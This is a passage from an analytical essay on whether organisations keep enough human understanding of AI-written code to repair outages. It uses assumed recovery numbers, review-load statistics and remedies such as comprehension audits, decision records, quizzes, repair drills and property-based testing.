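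Woodruff also mentions a tracker of major outages at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare. It lists 63 since 2020, an average of about nine a year, and 19 of them happened in 2026. But the tracker may have missed more of the older outages than the recent ones, and a rise at four companies could have many causes. Woodruff concedes that he can't point to a single outage caused by AI-written code.

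AI agents might help more with a shortage of experts than with any other condition, because a company can start another copy of an agent in seconds but can't go from 20 engineers to 200 in a morning. This assumes that the agents are available and can do the repair.

### One outage with assumed numbers

To see how much each of these changes matters, suppose a company passes wages from employers to their workers' banks. One afternoon its service fails 120 minutes before the banks' deadline. All the numbers below are assumptions.

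The company needs 5 minutes to notice the failure and 15 to try a rollback. If the rollback doesn't work, engineers need 50 minutes to diagnose the fault, 20 to write and test a fix, and 20 to install it and return to normal load. If diagnosis takes a quarter longer, they need 62.5 minutes for it. Some failures also delete payment records. Engineers can restore these from a backup in 30 minutes, but without one they have to rebuild them from the employers' files, which takes 30 hours.

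| Situation | Calculation (minutes) | Recovery time | Compared with 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback works | 5 + 15 | 20 min | 100 min to spare |
| Rollback fails | 5 + 15 + 50 + 20 + 20 | 110 min | 10 min to spare |
| Rollback fails and diagnosis is a quarter slower | 5 + 15 + 62.5 + 20 + 20 | 122.5 min | 2.5 min late |
| Rollback works, records deleted, backup intact | 5 + 15 + 30 | 50 min | 70 min to spare |
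| Rollback works, records and backups deleted | 5 + 15 + 1,800 | 30 h 20 min | 28 h 20 min late |

In the third row, the slower diagnosis makes the company miss the deadline, but only because the failed rollback has already used up most of the spare time. The failed rollback delays the company by 90 minutes and the slower diagnosis by 12.5. If the deadline had been five minutes later, the wages would have arrived on time despite the slower diagnosis. When rollback works, diagnosis can take a week without delaying wages.

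A slowdown of a quarter is close to what Oertel and colleagues measured for generated code. If their ratio of 2.7 for unseen code held here, recovery would take about 195 minutes, and the company would miss the deadline by well over an hour. Measurements on short methods may not apply to an outage, but the example suggests that companies should worry more about code nobody has read than about code someone has read too quickly.

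The time before the damage spreads or becomes permanent (T) affects whether the company recovers in time as much as anything the engineers do. If the company had only 15 minutes, as a trading firm might, it would recover too late even with a working rollback, so it would need a control that stops the program automatically. If it had 24 hours, it would be too late only if it lost the backups. Recovery would then take 30 hours, and understanding the code better would hardly shorten that, because the engineers would spend the time collecting files from employers.

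AI-written code may therefore do less damage by slowing diagnosis than by making rollback fail more often. If rollback fails in 20 outages out of 100 instead of 10, twice as many outages depend on how fast someone can find the fault. Coding agents could make rollback fail more often by adding more changes on top of old defects. Google's reported one-third fall in rollbacks doesn't settle this, because it measures how often engineers rolled back, not how often a rollback would have worked.

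### Whether any software failure has been a systemic collapse

Knight's error did some harm outside the firm. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. But the market stayed open, and nobody outside the firm lost a service they depended on. During Facebook's outage, many small businesses lost a service they use to reach customers, but it was back that evening.

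CrowdStrike's outage spread faster than anyone could undo it, but it was a systemic collapse only if lost income counts as lasting harm. Airlines never got back the money they lost on cancelled flights, though their computers and data survived. If lost income were enough, Microsoft's November outage and many ordinary strikes and snowstorms would also count as systemic collapses. It seems better to reserve the term for failures that cause harm such as deaths, permanently lost records or organisations that never reopen.

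By that standard, the closest case may be the North American blackout of 14 August 2003. Early that afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, stopped working without warning. The operators didn't realise this for more than an hour, and they missed the signs that power lines were failing. About two hours after the alarms stopped, the failure spread within minutes across parts of eight US states and Ontario. About 50 million people lost power, some for days. Epidemiologists later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City.

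The investigation by the US and Canadian governments found several causes, including trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too close to its lines, so calling this a software failure is debatable. The blackout otherwise fits the definition. A person wrote the faulty code, and the software's makers took weeks to find the defect, which appeared only when two parts of the program used the same data at almost the same instant. Engineers had restored the power long before then. To prevent the blackout, the operators needed to know that the alarms had stopped, though not why, and more than half of T had passed before they found out.

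## Whether organisations can keep the knowledge they would need

The easiest time to learn how a program works is before it fails, when there is no deadline for repairing it. In principle, a company could have its engineers read all new code as it arrives, so that someone always knows it. Whether they have enough hours for this depends partly on how much code arrives and how fast they can read it.

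### How much new code a team can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures the output of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that colleagues can review before the changes are merged into the codebase. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on the use of AI tools. The average developer submitted about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and about 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled around 90% of them as AI-authored. Lines changed per developer rose from 5,246 to 12,505 a month.

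Assume a developer can carefully read 200 lines an hour and spends eight hours a week reading colleagues' changes. In a four-week month, she reads 6,400 lines. That is more than the average colleague produced in early 2025, but only about half of what the average colleague produces now.

| Assumed reading speed | Share read, early 2025 | Share read, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lines an hour | 61% | 26% |
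| 200 lines an hour | all | 51% |
| 400 lines an hour | all | all |

At 200 lines an hour, reading everything would take each developer nearly 16 hours a week, and each line would still have only one reader besides its author. If output per developer had grown eightfold, as Anthropic reports for its own engineers, the eight hours would cover about 15% of the code.

AI might help people read code faster without helping them understand it better. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. But in a test by White and colleagues, students understood code no better with AI explanations than without them.

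At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approvals without comment doubled, which suggests that careful attention didn't grow with the load. However, a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong.

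Reviewers were already scarce before AI, as ezyang (2026) points out in *Read Less, Steer More*, and many changes to open-source projects get no second reader. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes. But they warn that such measures miss incidents and problems that appear later, so understanding could decline without these numbers changing. They also found that AI adoption raised the number of pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. Engineers' knowledge of long-established systems may therefore be going out of date more slowly than Ginac's account of divergence suggests.

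### Finding out who still understands a system

A company that can't read all its code needs to know which parts nobody understands. The usual measures of this rely on records of who wrote which code. The truck factor, for example, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) reports that Avelino and colleagues estimated it at two or fewer for about two thirds of 133 popular projects.

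These measures assume that people who wrote code understand it. Wheeler argues that this assumption no longer holds with AI, because the record looks the same whether a developer studied the agent's code, skimmed it or merged it unread. At the appointment company, four engineers might each have merged agent-written changes to the cancellation code. The truck factor would then imply that the company could safely lose two of them, even if none of the four had read the code.

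Wheeler thinks that no adjustment, such as giving more weight to slow reviews or leaving out lines that agents wrote, can fix these measures. This seems too strong, because Oertel's participants found errors faster in code they had generated than in code they had never seen. The name on a change is therefore still a hint about whom to call, though probably a weaker one when the agent did so well that the developer had nothing to correct.

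The alternative is to test understanding directly. Wheeler suggests checking whether someone can predict what the system will do with new input, find where a change belongs, and explain why a design decision was made. A practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues proposes a simple quarterly check. The team lists the files that change most often, notes which ones AI wrote, and tests "whether two engineers can explain each one". Having two engineers who can explain each file protects the team if one is away or leaves, and questioning them separately prevents one from repeating the other's answer.

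The questions should cover failures as well as normal operation. If someone had asked what the cancellation code does when the text-message provider returns an error, an engineer who traced the answer would have found the defect before it froze the website. Testing 20 components this way, with half an hour per engineer and an examiner present, would take 40 hours of staff time each quarter, plus preparation.

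Wheeler concedes that people can rehearse an explanation without understanding it. They may also hide what they don't know if managers use the results to judge them, so Tavantzis and colleagues recommend measuring whole teams and keeping the scores out of performance reviews. No one has shown that a good score means a quick repair. Wheeler predicts that systems with a healthy truck factor but poor measured understanding will take longer to recover from unfamiliar failures and need more second attempts at a fix. Testing this would require a measure that works for a whole team and system, but Wheeler says the validated measures cover only individuals and small pieces of code.

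In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose penalties for companies developing advanced AI whose staff fail such tests. Other software companies could adopt the same system. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, and the people responsible for it would explain it without AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. Together they would have to show that they thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves. They would not have to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, because nobody can fully explain that yet. If they failed, they would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they could explain it. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its permission to release software.

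Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check AI's work more carefully if they know they may have to explain it, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking. The researchers audit only a sample to keep the cost modest. Suppose nobody understands 40 of a company's 200 software components. Auditors who pick 10 at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 40. If nobody understands just one component, their chance of picking it is 5%. Auditors can therefore detect a general decline in understanding by choosing components at random, but they would probably miss the single component that causes a disaster unless they choose the ones whose failure would do most harm.

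### Remedies that build understanding

The most direct remedy is for developers to write the important parts by hand. Mario Zechner, who created the agent software Pi, recommends this for a system's architecture and the interfaces between its parts. He also tells developers to generate no more code in a day than they can review. Willison (2026), who quotes him, agrees that developers should slow down but is "not convinced" that writing by hand is the best way to do it.

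In Oertel's experiment, writing a short method by hand took ten minutes longer than using AI. It made the later search for errors somewhat faster, but that advantage may fade within months. A company also has to guess which parts of its software are important. One practitioner lists login, payments, data deletion and database changes. The code that froze the appointment website sends a text message and frees an appointment, so it might not have been on that list.

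Ginac would let agents write such code but have engineers work out the riskiest changes again themselves. The company sets a threshold in advance, such as any change that touches a shared service or live data. For each change above the threshold, the responsible engineer works out a solution without AI and defends it, and also reviews the agent's solution. Both the change that broke the payment service's duplicate check and the new cancellation code would have met this threshold. But in many companies most changes touch live data, so a threshold this low could use up much of the time agents save. Ginac accepts that his remedy slows delivery and doesn't claim to have validated it. Shen and Tamkin's results give it some indirect support, since the developers who worked without AI learned more about the library they used.

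Recording design decisions takes much less work. In a decision record, the team writes down what it chose, why, and what it rejected. A sentence explaining that the clinics insist on confirming a cancellation before freeing the appointment might take five minutes to write, and it would stop a repairer from reversing the two steps.

A record helps only if people read it and keep it accurate. Naur's group B had extensive documentation and still proposed additions that ignored it. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues widely recommend decision records, but the review didn't evaluate whether the records work. The best argument for them is that they preserve reasons that nobody can recover from the code.

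*Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a tool that arranges such reasons into a guided route through a codebase. The route is built from waypoints, each of which can be a user's need, a design decision, a piece of code, a test or an open question. The developer links waypoints on a map, puts some in order and writes a commentary that leads from one to the next. At the appointment company, a tour might begin with the clinics' rule, continue to the cancellation code and its tests, and end with an open question about what happens when a text message fails. An AI model compares the map with recent changes and flags what is missing or out of date. People write the explanations, because Storey thinks that writing them builds understanding.

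Storey's experience shows how easily people skip this work. One evening she made more than 20 changes to the tool with AI and added none of them to its map. The next day, the AI check found that one of them contradicted a recorded design decision, so a new colleague would have read the opposite of what the code did. She wrote the correction some days later. She found the recording "tedious" even with AI's help, though it helped her pick up the work again weeks later. Storey invented the tool, and her report is the main evidence for it so far. She says she hasn't yet shown that tours reduce comprehension debt.

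Quizzes take less effort. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, has an agent explain each change, starting with what was there before and why it is being changed. The agent then asks five questions, and he doesn't pass the code on to colleagues until he can answer them. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator" because it stops him from producing code faster than he can understand it. He reports only that the method works for him and that many colleagues find it valuable. Wheeler also cites an experiment in which an intervention protected novice programmers' understanding, which AI would otherwise have weakened. If the agent misunderstood the change, though, its explanation and questions may contain the same mistake.

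Repair drills are the closest practice to a real failure. Someone plants a fault in a copy of the system, and the engineers on duty have to find it without AI. Ginac proposes diagnosing a planted fault as one way to assess what a maintainer knows. A half-day drill for four engineers takes 16 hours of their time, plus the work of preparing the fault and the copy. Bainbridge argues that people learn to handle unusual situations only by doing so, with feedback, which is a reason to expect drills to help. The argument doesn't establish how many drills a company needs, and practice on one fault may be little help with the next.

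A drill also measures t(diagnose). If a team needs three hours to find a planted fault in a service that can be down for only two, the company knows it can't rely on that team's understanding. It can then have the team practise more, or prepare a way to restore the service without a diagnosis. The team should repeat the drill with an agent, since that is how it will normally work, and compare the times.

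### Remedies that limit the damage

Other remedies, such as rollback and isolation, reduce the harm from a failure without teaching anyone how the code works. Ginac keeps these separate from the first kind because a company can easily mistake one for the other. Amazon says that after its recent incidents it began requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, and that it corrected an internal wiki page from which an AI tool had drawn bad advice. Both steps seem sensible, but neither would show whether anyone understood the software that failed.

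Fault injection can be used to find defects or to practise repairing them. Engineers cause a failure on purpose, for example by cutting off an outside supplier, and see what happens. If the appointment company had made text messages fail on a copy of its website, it could have found the defect with no patients waiting. Having an agent fix the defect would make the company safer but teach its engineers little, whereas looking for the cause themselves would give them practice at repair.

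Fault injection takes engineers' time, and they need a realistic copy of the system unless they test on the live one, which puts users at some risk. It also finds only the defects that the chosen failures trigger. Cutting off a supplier wouldn't have revealed Microsoft's connection-handling defect, which appeared under heavy load.

Ginac also recommends property-based testing, in which engineers state something that must always be true and a program generates many inputs to look for one that makes it false. For the payment service, the rule might be that no purchase is ever charged twice, however many replies get lost. Once someone has written the rule, the test can run on every change with little extra work, and it could have caught the misplaced key before any customer paid $80. But the test can't prove the code correct, because it tries only some of the possible inputs. Someone also has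 to know which rules matter, so a company that has lost all understanding of its software would struggle to write them.

### How much understanding is enough

Some practitioners want people to understand all the code they release. One tells developers to "never ship code" they can't explain, and another wants at least one person to understand each AI-written change fully before release. Bodkin and colleagues are nearly as strict, and argue that approving AI's work without understanding it is meaningless. The arithmetic suggests that a team whose output has doubled would have to read very fast or spend about two days a week reading to meet this standard, unless it produced less code, as Zechner recommends.

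Goedecke thinks people have never needed to know everything, since every mental model leaves out some detail. But somebody else usually understood the parts that people ignored, which is also the reply to Haldar's argument about abstraction.

Willison takes a middle position. If a piece of code just fetches data and displays it, he is content to try it out, guess how it works and glance over it. But he thinks developers need to understand the core of an application to reason confidently about it. This approach would save a lot of reading, but developers would have to judge in advance which code is simple. The cancellation code, for example, looked simple, and the engineer who approved it had skimmed it.

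Litt sets a different standard, which he calls "understand to participate". He thinks checking an agent's work is becoming a weaker reason to understand code, as agents get better at checking it themselves. In his view, people still need to know the system well enough to have ideas about what to do next and discuss them with the agent. Litt is talking about the creative side of building software, and he doesn't claim that this much understanding is enough to repair it.

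Meeting Litt's standard might often be enough to repair the software if an agent is available. An engineer at the appointment company who met it would know that cancellations and bookings share the same connections and that clinics want patients to get a confirmation first. She might not remember the line that leaves a connection occupied, but she could send the agent to the right place and reject a fix that broke the clinics' rule. Without an agent, she would have to find the line herself. She would still start well ahead of someone new to the software, although nobody has measured by how much.

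How much people need to understand for repairs should also depend on T. If a failure does its damage within minutes, as at Knight Capital, the money is better spent on automatic limits. If a service can be down for a week, engineers can probably learn what they need after it fails. Understanding the code in advance is most valuable when the company has a few hours and can't count on rollback.

A company would have time to concentrate on those services. Ten developers work about 1,600 hours a month. At the volumes He and colleagues found, and the assumed 200 lines an hour, reading all their code would take 625 of those hours, or 39%. Reading only the most critical fifth would take 125 hours, and the quarterly tests and one drill would add about 19 hours a month, bringing the total to 9% of the team's time. That is a modest share for a team that merges twice as much as before. Four fifths of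 the code would still have no careful reader, so the company would also need to limit the damage from failures there.

Companies may not do even this much, because it lowers output every month and helps only in a failure that may never happen. Much of the harm from such a failure may also fall on people outside the company. The firm studied by He and colleagues set its target in merged pull requests, which didn't show how much less people were reviewing. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go without human review. A regulator could go further for services that many others depend on. The PRA, for example, could ask banks to rehearse one of their "severe but plausible" scenarios without AI.
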